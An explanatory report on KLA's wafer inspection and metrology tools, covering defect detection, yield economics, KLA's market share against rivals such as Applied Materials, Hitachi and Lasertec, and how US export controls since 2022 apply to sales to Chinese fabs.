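# KLA and chip inspection tools as a chokepoint in advanced chipmaking

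## What process control does in a chip factory and what KLA sells

KLA Corporation, of Milpitas, California, makes machines that find defects and measure features on computer chips during manufacturing. The industry calls this work process control, and KLA is the largest supplier of equipment for it. Since 2022, the United States has restricted what KLA may sell to China's advanced chip factories. Export policy analysts count such machines among the "chokepoints" of chipmaking, meaning inputs that the United States and its allies could withhold to slow China's chip industry. Whether KLA fits that label depends first on what its machines do and what happens to a factory without them.

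### Building a chip and checking it

A chip factory, or fab, makes many copies of the same chip side by side on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 200 or 300 millimetres across and about as thick as a credit card. It builds all the copies together, one layer at a time. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cycle for a single layer. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer, and the film is coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves the resist in the shape of that pattern. An etching tool cuts the same shape into the film underneath. Cleaning tools strip off what is left, a polishing tool flattens the surface, and the fab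 starts on the next layer. At some points the fab implants atoms into the wafer instead of etching it.

A chip may have dozens of layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. According to KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), most advanced designs need hundreds of steps, and the fab repeats many of them.

Any of those steps can go wrong. *PWDD-Net*, a 2026 paper on detecting defects in patterned wafers, lists scratches, contamination, stray particles, uneven coating, blocked etching, and open or short circuits as the common faults. Their causes include impure materials, temperature swings, misaligned lithography and worn machinery. The next layer may bury the damage within hours, so fabs pull wafers from the line between steps to check them.

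Inspection searches a wafer for defects that may or may not be there and produces a map of suspicious spots. Metrology measures something that is supposed to be there, such as the width of a line or the thickness of a film, and produces a number to compare with a target. A fab needs both because each can miss problems that the other catches. Inspection machines commonly compare each chip with its neighbours, so if every line on the wafer is two nanometres too wide, the chips all match and the machine finds nothing. A width measurement would catch that error, but it would miss a particle a millimetre away from the spot it measured.

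Electrical testing uses different equipment and comes after the last layer is done. The fab touches probes to each chip and runs signals through it, then cuts up the wafer, discards the chips that failed and packages the rest, which go through a final test. Khan and colleagues treat testers as a separate market, with Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States among the leading suppliers. A test can show that a chip has failed, but it is much worse at showing which of several hundred steps caused the failure, and by then the wafer has been through all of them.

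### The main types of tool

Most inspection of patterned wafers is optical. The machine moves the wafer under a lens, records an image of each chip, subtracts the image of a neighbouring chip that should be identical, and flags any difference. In a bright-field tool, the sensor collects light that the surface reflects straight back, and a defect appears as a small change in brightness. A dark-field tool places its sensor outside the path of the direct reflection, so a smooth surface looks black, while a particle or scratch scatters light sideways and shows up as a bright point.

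Both methods become less effective when defects are smaller than the wavelength of the light. *High-Sensitivity Defect Inspection for Unpatterned Wafers* (2026) describes how bright-field images lose contrast at that scale and presents dark-field scattering as the more sensitive alternative for bare wafers. It names KLA's Puma and Surfscan machines as commercial examples. But dark-field signals also weaken quickly as particles shrink. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light falls with the sixth power of the particle's diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters one sixty-fourth as much light. Toolmakers compensate with shorter wavelengths, brighter sources and better sensors, or by inspecting each spot for longer.

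Electron beams get around the wavelength problem because they focus to a spot a few nanometres wide. *Submicrometer Microelectronics Dimensional Metrology*, a paper from 1987, describes a design still recognisable in today's tools. An electron gun produces a fine beam that sweeps across the wafer point by point in a rectangular raster, and a detector builds an image from the electrons that come off the surface. The beam also reveals some faults that light cannot. If a contact does not connect to the circuit beneath it, charge collects there and the contact appears brighter or darker than its neighbours, even though its surface looks perfect.

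Electron-beam inspection is slow. A single beam that records 100 million pixels a second, each ten nanometres square, would take 82 days to scan a 300-millimetre wafer once, because the wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. *Consideration of arrayed e-beam microcolumn based systems potentialities for wafer defects inspection* (2008) put the optical tools of its day at about one square centimetre every ten seconds, or roughly a wafer an hour. Kazmiruk and Savitskaja (2008) reported in *Electron Optic Design of Arrayed E-Beam Microcolumns Based Systems for Wafer Defects* that an electron-beam system looking for defects of 10 to 30 nanometres would need about 1,000 columns working in parallel to match the speed of an optical one. Both kinds of machine have improved since then, but optical tools are still faster. *BWD-DETR* (2026) describes electron-beam inspection as too slow for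 rapid checks of whole wafers, because its field of view is so much smaller, and adds that a strong beam can damage the sample.

Fabs therefore split the work. *Balancing the Efficiency and Sensitivity of Defect Inspection of Non-Patterned Wafers* (2024) describes how an optical tool scans quickly and records rough coordinates, and an electron microscope then examines those locations more closely, a stage known as review. Engineers use review to separate harmless specks from real faults, and they can often identify the cause, since a flake from a chamber wall looks different from a collapsed line. In electron-beam inspection, the beam is used to find defects rather than to review ones already located. Fabs use it on small areas where engineers expect faults that an optical tool would miss.

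Photomasks have their own inspection machines because a flaw in a mask prints at every exposure, on every wafer, until someone finds it, while a particle on one wafer spoils only a chip or two. The inspection tool passes light through the mask or reflects it off the surface, then compares the result with an identical area or with the original design file. Masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns, work as mirrors, so the tool has to use reflected light.

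Three measurements make up most of metrology:

- Overlay is the alignment of one layer with the layer below. The fab prints small targets in both, and an optical tool measures the offset between them, either from an image or from the way two stacked gratings diffract light. Engineers feed the result back to the lithography machine to correct the next wafers. If the offset grows too large, a contact misses its transistor or touches the wrong one.
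- Line width, which engineers call the critical dimension, can come from an electron microscope. As the beam crosses a line the signal peaks at each edge, and the distance between the peaks gives the width. An optical alternative shines light on a grating of many identical lines and works out which line shape would produce the spectrum that comes back. It is faster, but it yields an average over the grating and depends on a good model.
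- Film thickness comes from reflected light as well. Some of the light bounces off the top of the film and some off the bottom, and the two parts interfere. The colour and polarisation of the combined reflection give the thickness, often to a fraction of a nanometre.

### What a defect costs

The share of chips on a wafer that work is the yield. The simplest model of it supposes that fatal defects land at random, independently of one another, with an average density of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then collects AD of them on average, and the chance that it collects none is

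Y = e^(−AD)

A large processor might measure 6 square centimetres. At a density of 0.1 its yield is e^(−0.6), about 55%. At 0.2 it is e^(−1.2), about 30%. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 90 whole chips of that size, so the doubling cuts the harvest from about 49 good chips to 27, at the same cost per wafer. For a chip of 1 square centimetre the same doubling takes the yield from 90% to 82%, which is a nuisance. (Real defects tend to cluster, which wastes several on one chip and spares others, so the model is usually somewhat pessimistic. The way yield depends on area survives the correction.)

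Each additional step also lowers the chance that a chip survives the whole process. If a process has 500 steps and a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^500, or about 61%. To raise that to 90%, the fab would have to cut the failure rate at each step from one in a thousand to about one in 4,700. To do that, it has to find out which steps are failing and how, because being careful in general is not enough.

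The timing of inspection also matters, because the number of wafers at risk equals the machine's rate multiplied by the delay before detection. Suppose, for illustration, that an etching machine that handles 20 wafers an hour begins to shed particles. If the fab inspects one of its wafers every two hours, about 40 go through before anyone notices. With one inspection a day, 480 do. If nothing catches the fault until the electrical test sixty days later, the machine will have handled 28,800 wafers. The fab also keeps spending money on those wafers, since each still has hundreds of steps ahead of it.

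Fabs inspect samples rather than checking everything after every step, because the machines are expensive and each check delays a wafer. They set the sampling rate based on how often they expect things to go wrong.

Missed defects cost more in chips for artificial intelligence. The processors are very large, so a small increase in defects causes a large drop in yield, the share of chips that work. They also rely on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of several memory chips stacked on a base chip and connected vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole stack has an 89% chance; at 95% a layer, that drops to 54%. Makers test the chips before stacking them, so the losses come from defects that testing misses and damage that stacking causes. KLA says on its website that these memory chips have reduced redundancy, meaning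 fewer spare circuits to replace faulty ones. As a result, a defect that an ordinary memory chip would tolerate can ruin one of these.

### KLA's business

KLA Instruments and Tencor Instruments, two Californian firms that began operations in 1975 and 1976, merged in April 1997 as KLA-Tencor. The company shortened its name to KLA in 2019 and that year bought Orbotech, an Israeli maker of equipment for producing and inspecting printed circuit boards. The purchase expanded its business beyond wafers to the boards and packages that hold finished chips.

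KLA's semiconductor process control segment still brought in 90% of the company's $12.2 billion revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The rest came about evenly from deposition and etching tools for specialised chips, such as sensors and power devices, and from the circuit-board and component business. Service contracts and other support, across all segments, made up 22% of revenue. KLA's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows the same proportions a year later, with process control accounting for $12.2 billion of the $13.6 billion total.

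KLA sells most of the tool types described above, but fabs buy electrical testers for finished wafers and electron microscopes that measure line width from other companies. KLA's products include optical and electron-beam inspection tools, review microscopes, the Teron machines for photomasks, the Archer series for overlay, and the SpectraShape and SpectraFilm series for line shape and film thickness. KLA also sells wafers with built-in sensors that record the conditions inside another company's machine as they travel through it. Its software gathers the data from all these sources and looks for patterns. KLA's *Annual report* (2026) lists customers' products ranging from data storage to light-emitting diodes, but the chokepoint argument concerns the tools for advanced chips.

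### The chokepoint claim, and whether fabs need the tools

Khan and colleagues define a chokepoint as an item "necessary for advanced chip production" that only the United States and its allies make, and in which China's capability is low, minimal or absent. They add in a note that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy, is expensive, takes unwritten know-how to make, and has few suppliers. They count wafer inspection and photomask inspection as chokepoints, but not some cheaper process-monitoring instruments.

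Applied to KLA, and with the condition that governments actually use their leverage, the claim needs four premises:

1. Advanced chipmaking needs process control tools.
2. No adequate supplier lies outside the reach of the United States and its allies.
3. Those governments can deny the tools to China, and do.
4. China cannot replace them soon.

Advanced chipmaking seems to require process control tools. Khan and colleagues rank them among the most essential and valuable tools after lithography. KLA goes further and says that manufacturing advanced AI chips would be "impossible" without the ability to detect nanoscale defects, but it sells the tools that detect them and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

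Fabs' spending is better evidence. Khan and colleagues' market sizes for 2019 add up to about $6.6 billion for process control, a tenth of the $66.4 billion they record for fabrication equipment. Smiley (2026) gives a lower share, 7.4% for fiscal 2025, in *KLA Corporation (KLAC)*, an analysis for a student investment fund at the University of Iowa. That is probably too low, since KLA's process control revenue alone, including service, is 8% of the $133 billion equipment market that Smiley uses. Let us generously assume that a fab could cut the cost of each wafer by a tenth by doing without process control. A rise in defect density from 0.10 to 0.118 would still cancel the saving on the 6-square-centimetre chip, so no manufacturer free to buy the tools would go without them.

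But the comparison is different for a Chinese fab that can't freely buy these tools because of export controls. It can run with less inspection and accept a lower yield. If yield falls from 55% to 30%, the fab has to process 1.8 times as many wafers for each good chip. That would ruin a commercial foundry, but a government that wants the chips badly enough might accept it. Designers can also reduce the loss by replacing one large chip with six small ones in a single package, each of which yields 82% even at the higher defect density, or by switching off the faulty parts of a processor so the rest can be sold. The fab can rely more on electrical testing and keep using its existing inspection tools for as long as spare parts last. The premise is therefore literally false, because a fab can keep running without new process control tools.

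The objection holds only if defect density stays at 0.2, but the density can rise once engineers lose the means of finding out what is wrong. At 0.5, 5% of the large chips work, and at 1.0 about one in 400 does. On a settled process, where engineers have already found the main faults, the density might rise slowly. A new process starts with a high density, and engineers use inspection to bring it down. KLA notes that yield becomes more sensitive to the size and density of defects as features shrink, so inspection matters most at the advanced nodes the controls target.

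Subsidies also cannot make up for all the losses from low yield. A wasted wafer uses up time on every other machine in the fab, including lithography machines that China has difficulty importing. If the number of wafers a fab can expose is fixed, a fall in yield from 55% to 30% cuts its output of working chips by 45%, however much the state spends. Some defects also weaken a chip so that it passes testing but fails in use, and yield figures do not count those failures.

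So fabs need process control for economic reasons, and how much they need it depends on what they are making. The need is strong for large chips made in high volume on new processes, such as AI processors, and weak for small chips made on a process that already works. The harm from denying a fab tools also depends on which tools it still has. Losing access to the newest model of a tool is much less harmful than losing inspection altogether, and most of the calculations above are closer to the second case.

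## How large KLA's market share is and who else makes such tools

Process control tools can be a chokepoint only if China has no adequate supplier outside the reach of the United States and its allies. Whether it has one depends on where KLA's competitors are based and how well their machines do the same jobs. People who call the tools a chokepoint often cite KLA's market share, which published estimates put at about 55% to 74%, but that figure only compares KLA's sales with its competitors'.

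### Suppliers by type of tool

Khan and colleagues divided the 2019 market by type of tool and listed the top firms and the Chinese share for each. KLA comes first in the four largest categories.

| Type of tool | 2019 market | Top firms outside China | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect inspection | $3 billion | KLA, Applied Materials (US), Hitachi (Japan), ASML (Netherlands) | 1.3% |
| Line-width measurement | $1.6 billion | KLA, Hitachi, ASML, Onto Innovation (US), Applied Materials | 3.4% |
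| Photomask inspection and repair | $0.94 billion | KLA, Lasertec (Japan), Zeiss (Germany), Applied Materials | 0% |
| Film and wafer measurement | $0.54 billion | KLA, Bruker (Germany), Rigaku (Japan), Screen (Japan) | under 1% |
| Wafer-level packaging inspection | $0.2 billion | Camtek (Israel), Onto Innovation | 0% |

The four categories KLA led made up 92% of the process control market that year. But the table gives only the top firms and Chinese shares, not KLA's own share, so it doesn't show how large KLA's lead was.

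The Chinese firms in the table have combined sales of a little under $100 million, or about 1.5% of the market. Every other firm is American, Japanese, Dutch, German or Israeli. When Khan and colleagues total the allied contribution to the chip supply chain, they name Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea as allied regions, but not Israel. They still call packaging inspection a chokepoint, which assumes that Israel would go along with the United States.

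CSET's July 2025 update, which has figures for 2024, found that Chinese firms had gained market share since 2019 in six segments: polishing, etching and cleaning, deposition, wafer handling and probing, testing, and advanced packaging. Process control is not among them. This is some evidence that the 2019 picture still holds, but it is weaker than it looks. The figures are based on revenue that companies report to TechInsights, a market research firm, and CSET warns against using them to judge what a company can make. They also measure shares of a world market that has grown quickly. If a group of firms kept 1.5% of a market while it doubled, their sales would double but their market share would not change.

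The update calls lithography "the critical chokepoint" because Chinese firms made almost no progress in it in five years. Process control would also qualify by that test. Lithography still has a stronger claim, because only ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns, while several companies make process control tools.

According to CSET, the United States gained share only in two kinds of packaging equipment, so its share of process control did not rise. Yet KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2025) reports that the company's share of process control grew by nearly 2.5 percentage points over five years. If both are right and define the market in the same way, other American suppliers lost at least as much share as KLA gained.

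### Why estimates of KLA's share differ

Belcourt's *KLA Corporation*, an investor's profile of the company, puts KLA's share at about 55%, and the University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2026) puts it at roughly 60%. The highest figure is 73.8% for 2025, up from 72.6% the year before. It comes from *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) by Castellano, who runs the market research firm The Information Network.

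Castellano values the metrology and inspection market at $12.9 billion and puts KLA's share at 73.8%, which implies that KLA sold about $9.5 billion. But KLA's process control revenue was about $10.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

The difference in accounting years makes the mismatch worse. Calendar 2025 covers the second half of KLA's fiscal 2025 and the first half of its fiscal 2026. Process control revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2026, and averaging the two fiscal years gives about $11.6 billion for calendar 2025.

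Service revenue explains most of the gap. edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information*, which reproduces a note to KLA's accounts, breaks down fiscal 2025 revenue by product. Subtracting service, circuit-board equipment and the specialised deposition and etching tools leaves $8.6 billion in process control equipment sales, or 79% of the segment's revenue. If the proportion was the same in calendar 2025, these sales came to about $9.1 billion. That is within 5% of what Castellano's share implies, so he probably counts machines and leaves out most service revenue.

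Dividing KLA's full $11.6 billion by Castellano's market would wrongly give a share of 90%. The size of the market is uncertain too. GII's *Semiconductor Process Control Equipment Market* values it at $11.78 billion in 2025, which would make the same $9.5 billion of sales an 81% share. For KLA's share to be 55%, the market would have to be about $17 billion, which would mean including some $4 billion of equipment that Castellano leaves out and KLA hardly sells.

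Smiley's 7.4% for process control's share of equipment spending is too low, probably because of a similar confusion. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) also gives 7.4% as process control's share for 2025, but the number is most likely KLA's share alone. KLA's own $9.5 billion would be 7.4% of $128 billion, which is close to the $136.2 billion that TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives for sales of all chipmaking equipment that year.

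The ratio between KLA's share and its nearest rival's is a better guide than either share alone, because it doesn't depend on the estimated size of the market. KLA told investors in June 2026 that it was 7.5 times larger than its nearest competitor in process control, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* (2026). Castellano's shares, 73.8% for KLA and 9.8% for Applied Materials, give the same ratio, although his article says only "more than four times". Belcourt's ratio is 6.5. In its annual report, KLA says that it has many competitors in each of its markets and that some may have greater resources. KLA has legal reasons to stress its risks there and commercial reasons to stress its strength to investors, but the two statements are compatible, because Applied Materials is a larger company than KLA but sells much less process control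 equipment.

KLA's lead has also grown. In 2012 the top three suppliers, KLA, Hitachi High-Tech and Applied Materials, together held 71% of the market, according to figures from The Information Network reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *KLA doubles market share*. KLA alone holds more than that by Castellano's latest figures.

### Where KLA does not lead

Applied Materials is strongest in electron-beam systems. In December 2022 it announced that it had become the largest supplier of them, with over half the market. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, calls this kind of claim selective, because optical inspection was gaining ground at the time while Applied's position in the wider market was declining. This criticism doesn't refute the claim, since Applied can lead in electron beams and still be a distant second overall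 because optical inspection is the bigger business. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) 53rd Annual JPMorgan Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference summary* describes optical inspection as still dominant but electron-beam inspection as growing faster, so this could slowly change.

KLA does not sell the electron microscopes that measure line width, and Hitachi High-Tech is their main supplier. KLA's first place for line width in the 2019 table must therefore come from its optical tools. That row may also include overlay measurement, which has no row of its own.

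ASML entered electron-beam inspection in 2016 by buying the Taiwanese company Hermes Microvision. It also sells optical overlay tools that compete with KLA's Archer series, and it has the advantage of making the lithography machines that these tools help to correct.

KLA's main rival in photomask inspection is Lasertec. KLA's optical mask inspection machines use longer ultraviolet wavelengths than EUV. In 2019 Lasertec released the first machine that inspects patterned EUV masks with EUV light, so the mask appears much as it does in the lithography machine. Lasertec has dominated inspection with EUV light ever since, which shows that a smaller company can overtake KLA in one part of the market when the underlying technology changes.

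Nova, of Israel, and Onto Innovation, of Massachusetts, both make tools that use light to measure films and line shapes. Onto's profile for ISES, a semiconductor events organiser, lists many of the same kinds of products as KLA's catalogue, from tools for bare wafers and overlay to software for analysing factory data. But Lapedus reports in *Q4 Equipment Earnings* that Onto had sales of $987 million in 2024, less than a tenth of KLA's.

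KLA has gained ground in packaging inspection tools. In 2019, Khan and colleagues named only Camtek and Onto as suppliers of these tools. According to MarketBeat, KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, says the company took first place in process control for advanced wafer-level packaging in 2025. KLA expected more than $925 million of revenue from advanced packaging that year, up from just over $500 million in 2024, though those totals may include some of its deposition and etching tools.

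### What keeps KLA ahead

KLA is hard to catch partly because it spends so much on research and development. It spent $338 million in the March 2025 quarter, a rate of about $1.35 billion a year, which is more than Onto's total annual sales. About 27% of its 15,000 employees work in research and development. KLA owns more than 8,500 patents but says that no single one is essential to the company, so a rival would have to match many separate advances in light sources, lenses, sensors and software to catch up.

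Some of those parts are not for sale, because KLA designs certain critical components itself and has suppliers make them to its specifications. It counts custom optics among its main advantages. But KLA depends on a single supplier for some parts, which is a weakness.

The machines already in fabs may matter more. KLA has over 57,000 tools in use, with a median lifetime of 24 years, according to Quartr's account of the March 2026 investor day. For each layer that an inspection tool checks, engineers write a recipe that sets the wavelength and angle of the light and how large a difference counts as a defect. They judge the process by comparing new results with months of old ones. Even if a competitor's machine is equally sensitive, it will flag somewhat different spots. The fab then has to work out whether its process has changed or only its instrument, which few managers want to do in the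 middle of production.

KLA also funds new tools with money from servicing old ones. It says it earns more from servicing a tool over the tool's lifetime than from selling it, and multi-year contracts supply over 80% of its service revenue.

KLA also works closely with the companies that run the most advanced fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, provided about 19% of KLA's revenue in fiscal 2025. More than 1,600 KLA engineers help customers adapt the machines to their processes. When a fab develops a new process, a supplier working on site sees new kinds of defects before its competitors, who may never see them, and can design its next machine to detect them.

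### If only KLA left China

How much leverage KLA has alone depends on what would happen if it stopped supplying China while its Japanese, Dutch and Israeli rivals continued. This scenario assumes that Applied Materials and Onto would stop too, because a US order that stopped KLA would normally apply to them as well.

An advanced Chinese fab could still measure line width with Hitachi's microscopes. Nova and Screen could supply tools to measure film thickness, and Nova's could also measure line shape. ASML could supply overlay tools, and both ASML and Hitachi make electron-beam inspection tools. Camtek's tools could inspect the packages. The fab would lose some performance and spend months rewriting recipes, but it would have a substitute for each of these steps.

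KLA's photomask inspection tools would be harder to replace. China has no access to EUV lithography machines, so its fabs print their finest patterns with deep ultraviolet light, and KLA is the established supplier of inspection tools for those masks. Lasertec's best-known machine would be of little use because it inspects EUV masks, but Lasertec also makes tools for deep ultraviolet masks, which would give a Chinese fab a partial substitute.

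The serious gap would be in fast optical inspection of patterned wafers. Hitachi's dark-field machines would cover some of the work, but the main alternative to KLA for the most demanding bright-field inspection is Applied Materials, which has left in this scenario. Electron-beam tools are too slow to fill the gap. Optical inspection of patterned wafers is also where KLA earns the most. Its wafer inspection sales were $6.2 billion in fiscal 2025, or 72% of its process control equipment sales, although that figure includes bare-wafer and electron-beam tools, which have substitutes.

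The remaining suppliers would also be short of capacity, and would need time to expand even in the categories where their machines are good enough. By Castellano's figures, all companies other than KLA and Applied sold a combined total of about $2.1 billion of metrology and inspection equipment worldwide in 2025.

If Chinese customers could not buy from KLA, a Japanese company that developed a competitive bright-field tool would have the Chinese market almost to itself. Developing one might take five or ten years, because KLA's lead depends so much on accumulated engineering, and KLA's own rise in packaging shows that market positions can change in about that time. KLA's dominance alone would therefore give the United States real leverage for a while, but using that leverage would give competitors a strong incentive to end KLA's dominance.

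If the Japanese, Dutch and Israeli firms leave as well, the fab has no foreign supplier for any of these steps, and no outside competitor gains by filling the gap. This allied chokepoint does not depend on KLA's market share, and would exist even if KLA had 20% of the market and Hitachi had 60%.

The Supply Chain Explorer, an online database based partly on CSET's research that analysts use to find chokepoints, rates an input as most concentrated when suppliers from a single country control more than 75% of the market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. KLA's 73.8% would fall just short, but adding Applied's 9.8% brings the American share to at least 83.6%. By Belcourt's lower estimates, the two companies hold only about 63%, so the rating would depend on the shares of Onto and other American firms.

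Washington faced the same problem in 2018, when it cut off American supplies to Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory-chip maker that American prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets from Micron. In *Chip War* (2022), a history of the chip industry, Chris Miller groups KLA with Applied Materials and Lam Research as American makers of machinery that chipmakers cannot replace, and says only Japan has companies with some comparable products. By his account, US officials consulted the Japanese government before they acted, so that Japanese toolmakers would not take over the lost orders. Jinhua's production stopped within months. The case can't show what losing KLA alone would have done, because Jinhua lost all its American suppliers at once, and its new factory still relied on their engineers to get it running.

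## How US export controls have applied to KLA's tools since 2022

The US government cut off Fujian Jinhua in 2018 by adding it to the Entity List. The controls that have applied to KLA's tools since 2022 are more complicated, because they depend mostly on who is buying a tool and what the buyer will make with it. KLA can ship an inspection tool to one Chinese fab without a licence but have almost no chance of being allowed to ship the same tool to another. The third premise of the chokepoint claim, that governments can and do deny these tools to China, therefore has to be tested separately for each buyer.

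### Six routes to a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. A sale of process control equipment can come to need a licence in six ways:

- The tool is on the control list, and its entry requires a licence for China. The list sorts products into numbered entries, each with its own set of restricted destinations. Ordinary wafer inspection tools fall under entry 3B992, which restricts sales only to a few heavily sanctioned countries, and China is not one of them.
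- The buyer's fab makes advanced chips. This test ignores what the tool is and looks at where it is going.
- The buyer is on the Entity List, a BIS list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, even ordinary ones.
- A "US person", meaning an American citizen, resident or company, would deliver or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab. This covers equipment that is otherwise outside US jurisdiction.
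- A foreign direct product rule applies. A machine built abroad normally falls under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. These rules bring in other machines because they were made with American technology or contain chips that were.
- BIS has written to the seller directly and told it that certain sales need a licence.

KLA can apply for a licence to supply a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, but BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

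### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent letters to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials restricting shipments to advanced facilities in China, and it later turned those restrictions into rules for everyone, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

The general rule of 7 October 2022 (87 FR 62186) created a control-list entry for advanced chipmaking equipment, but the entry covered only machines that deposit films. The rule controlled inspection and metrology tools by how they were used. Any item under US jurisdiction now needed a licence if the seller knew it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese fab. For logic chips, "advanced" meant 16/14 nanometres or below, or transistors with a non-planar shape. For memory, it meant DRAM at 18 nanometres or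 below and flash chips with at least 128 layers. Sellers of chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if they could not find out what a Chinese fab made. The rule also introduced the restriction on US persons.

The use test mattered much more for KLA than the list did. The test covered the company's whole catalogue, including spare parts, and BIS did not have to define what makes an inspection tool advanced.

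In October 2023 BIS revised the equipment controls (88 FR 73424) to require a licence for sending equipment that inspects blank or patterned EUV masks anywhere in China. This was the first time the controls had named a process control tool that needed a licence for the whole country. The change had little immediate effect because China had no EUV lithography. BIS also relaxed the restriction on US persons so that individual Americans could keep working for toolmakers based in closely allied countries.

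The rule of 2 December 2024 (89 FR 96790) extended controls to more of KLA's main business. A new entry, 3B993, covers patterned-wafer inspection tools that take 300-millimetre wafers and can find defects of about 20 nanometres or smaller, along with some precise overlay and wafer-shape tools. An ordinary Chinese fab can still buy these without a licence. The entry matters for Entity List firms that BIS marked with a footnote because of their role in advanced chipmaking. If one of them is the buyer, a foreign-made tool falls under US law if it contains even one chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

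That footnote rule exempts tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, which the United States expects to run their own controls. It does not exempt tools shipped from Israel, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. The Israeli suppliers Nova and Camtek therefore need US permission to sell to the marked firms, as does KLA for tools it builds in Singapore. This lets the United States restrict Israeli sales to those firms without relying on Israel's cooperation.

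The Entity List covered only the companies it named, and Chinese chipmakers often put each fab in a separate company, so a listed firm could own a fab that needed no licence. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule (90 FR 47201) that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule for a year that November (90 FR 50857), during a trade truce with China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, so for now KLA can sell to an unlisted subsidiary if no other restriction applies.

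### Letters about Hua Hong

BIS's most important action on chipmaking tools in 2026 came in April, when it again used letters, this time to order several toolmakers to halt some shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Reuters' sources believed KLA was among the recipients, The Standard reported. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, states as fact that KLA received a letter, but it relies on the same Reuters report.

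One of the two facilities, Fab 6 in Shanghai, shows how hard the use test is to apply. Hua Hong's contract manufacturing arm, Huali, advertises it as a 28/22-nanometre site, well outside the advanced range. Reuters' sources said that Huali began developing 7-nanometre chips there in 2025 and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. A toolmaker that relied on the public description would have concluded that it needed no licence. A BIS letter removes the doubt by telling the company what to treat as advanced.

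Letters have drawbacks too. They are usually secret and bind only the companies that receive them, and under the Trump administration they have not always become rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the order would work only if it covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. His concern follows from the 25% threshold, which allows an American company's factory abroad to build a machine that US law does not cover.

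BIS also issued a large chip rule in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes affecting chips, data centres and the checks chip factories must make on their customers, but none that adds a control on inspection or metrology tools.

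### One inspection tool, four buyers

Suppose KLA builds an optical tool in California that inspects patterned 300-millimetre wafers for 20-nanometre defects. US law applies because the tool ships from the United States, regardless of any foreign direct product rule. The tool's control-list entry does not by itself require a licence for China. If BIS has sent no letter about the buyer, whether KLA needs a licence depends on two tests.

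| Buyer in China | Makes advanced chips? | On the Entity List? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fab, 28-nanometre logic | No | No | No licence needed |
| Chinese-owned fab, 7-nanometre logic | Yes | No | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Entity List firm, 28-nanometre logic | No | Yes | Licence needed, decision depends on the terms of the listing |
| Korean-owned fab, advanced memory | Yes | No | Licence needed, decided case by case |

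The 28-nanometre fab can buy a tool capable of much finer work than it needs, as long as KLA has reasonable grounds for knowing what the fab makes. These sales are a large business. KLA attributed the growth of its Chinese revenue in the first three months of 2026 mainly to "continued legacy node demand", meaning demand from older manufacturing generations, partly offset by export controls. The sales also create a risk for the controls, because the fab may later move to finer chips or pass the tool to someone who makes them.

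The restrictions on a firm on the Entity List depend largely on the wording of its entry. BIS added Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. It said it would presume refusal for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and would decide other applications case by case. An inspection tool useful at both 28 and 7 nanometres does not obviously meet the "uniquely required" test. BIS later tightened the terms for some of SMIC's fabs, but a listing can still allow licensed sales.

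Samsung and SK Hynix, the Korean memory makers, can get tools for their fabs in China, although a Chinese-owned fab making the same kind of chip would be refused them. The two companies used to receive these tools under standing permissions, but BIS withdrew those at the end of 2025 and gave them annual licences for 2026 instead. The United States can therefore still cut off these fabs, but it has not done so because that would hurt an ally.

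An inspection tool that stays in a fab for twenty years needs new lamps, software updates and recalibration. Each replacement part or software update is a new export and goes through the same tests as the original machine. If the 28-nanometre fab bought its tool legally in 2023 and switches to 7-nanometre chips in 2026, it can keep the tool, but KLA then needs a licence to send a part for it. If someone diverted the machine illegally, a separate provision, General Prohibition 10, bars companies from knowingly servicing it. The restriction on US persons also prevents KLA from sending its own staff to service a Japanese-made tool in an advanced Chinese fab, even if US law does not cover the tool.

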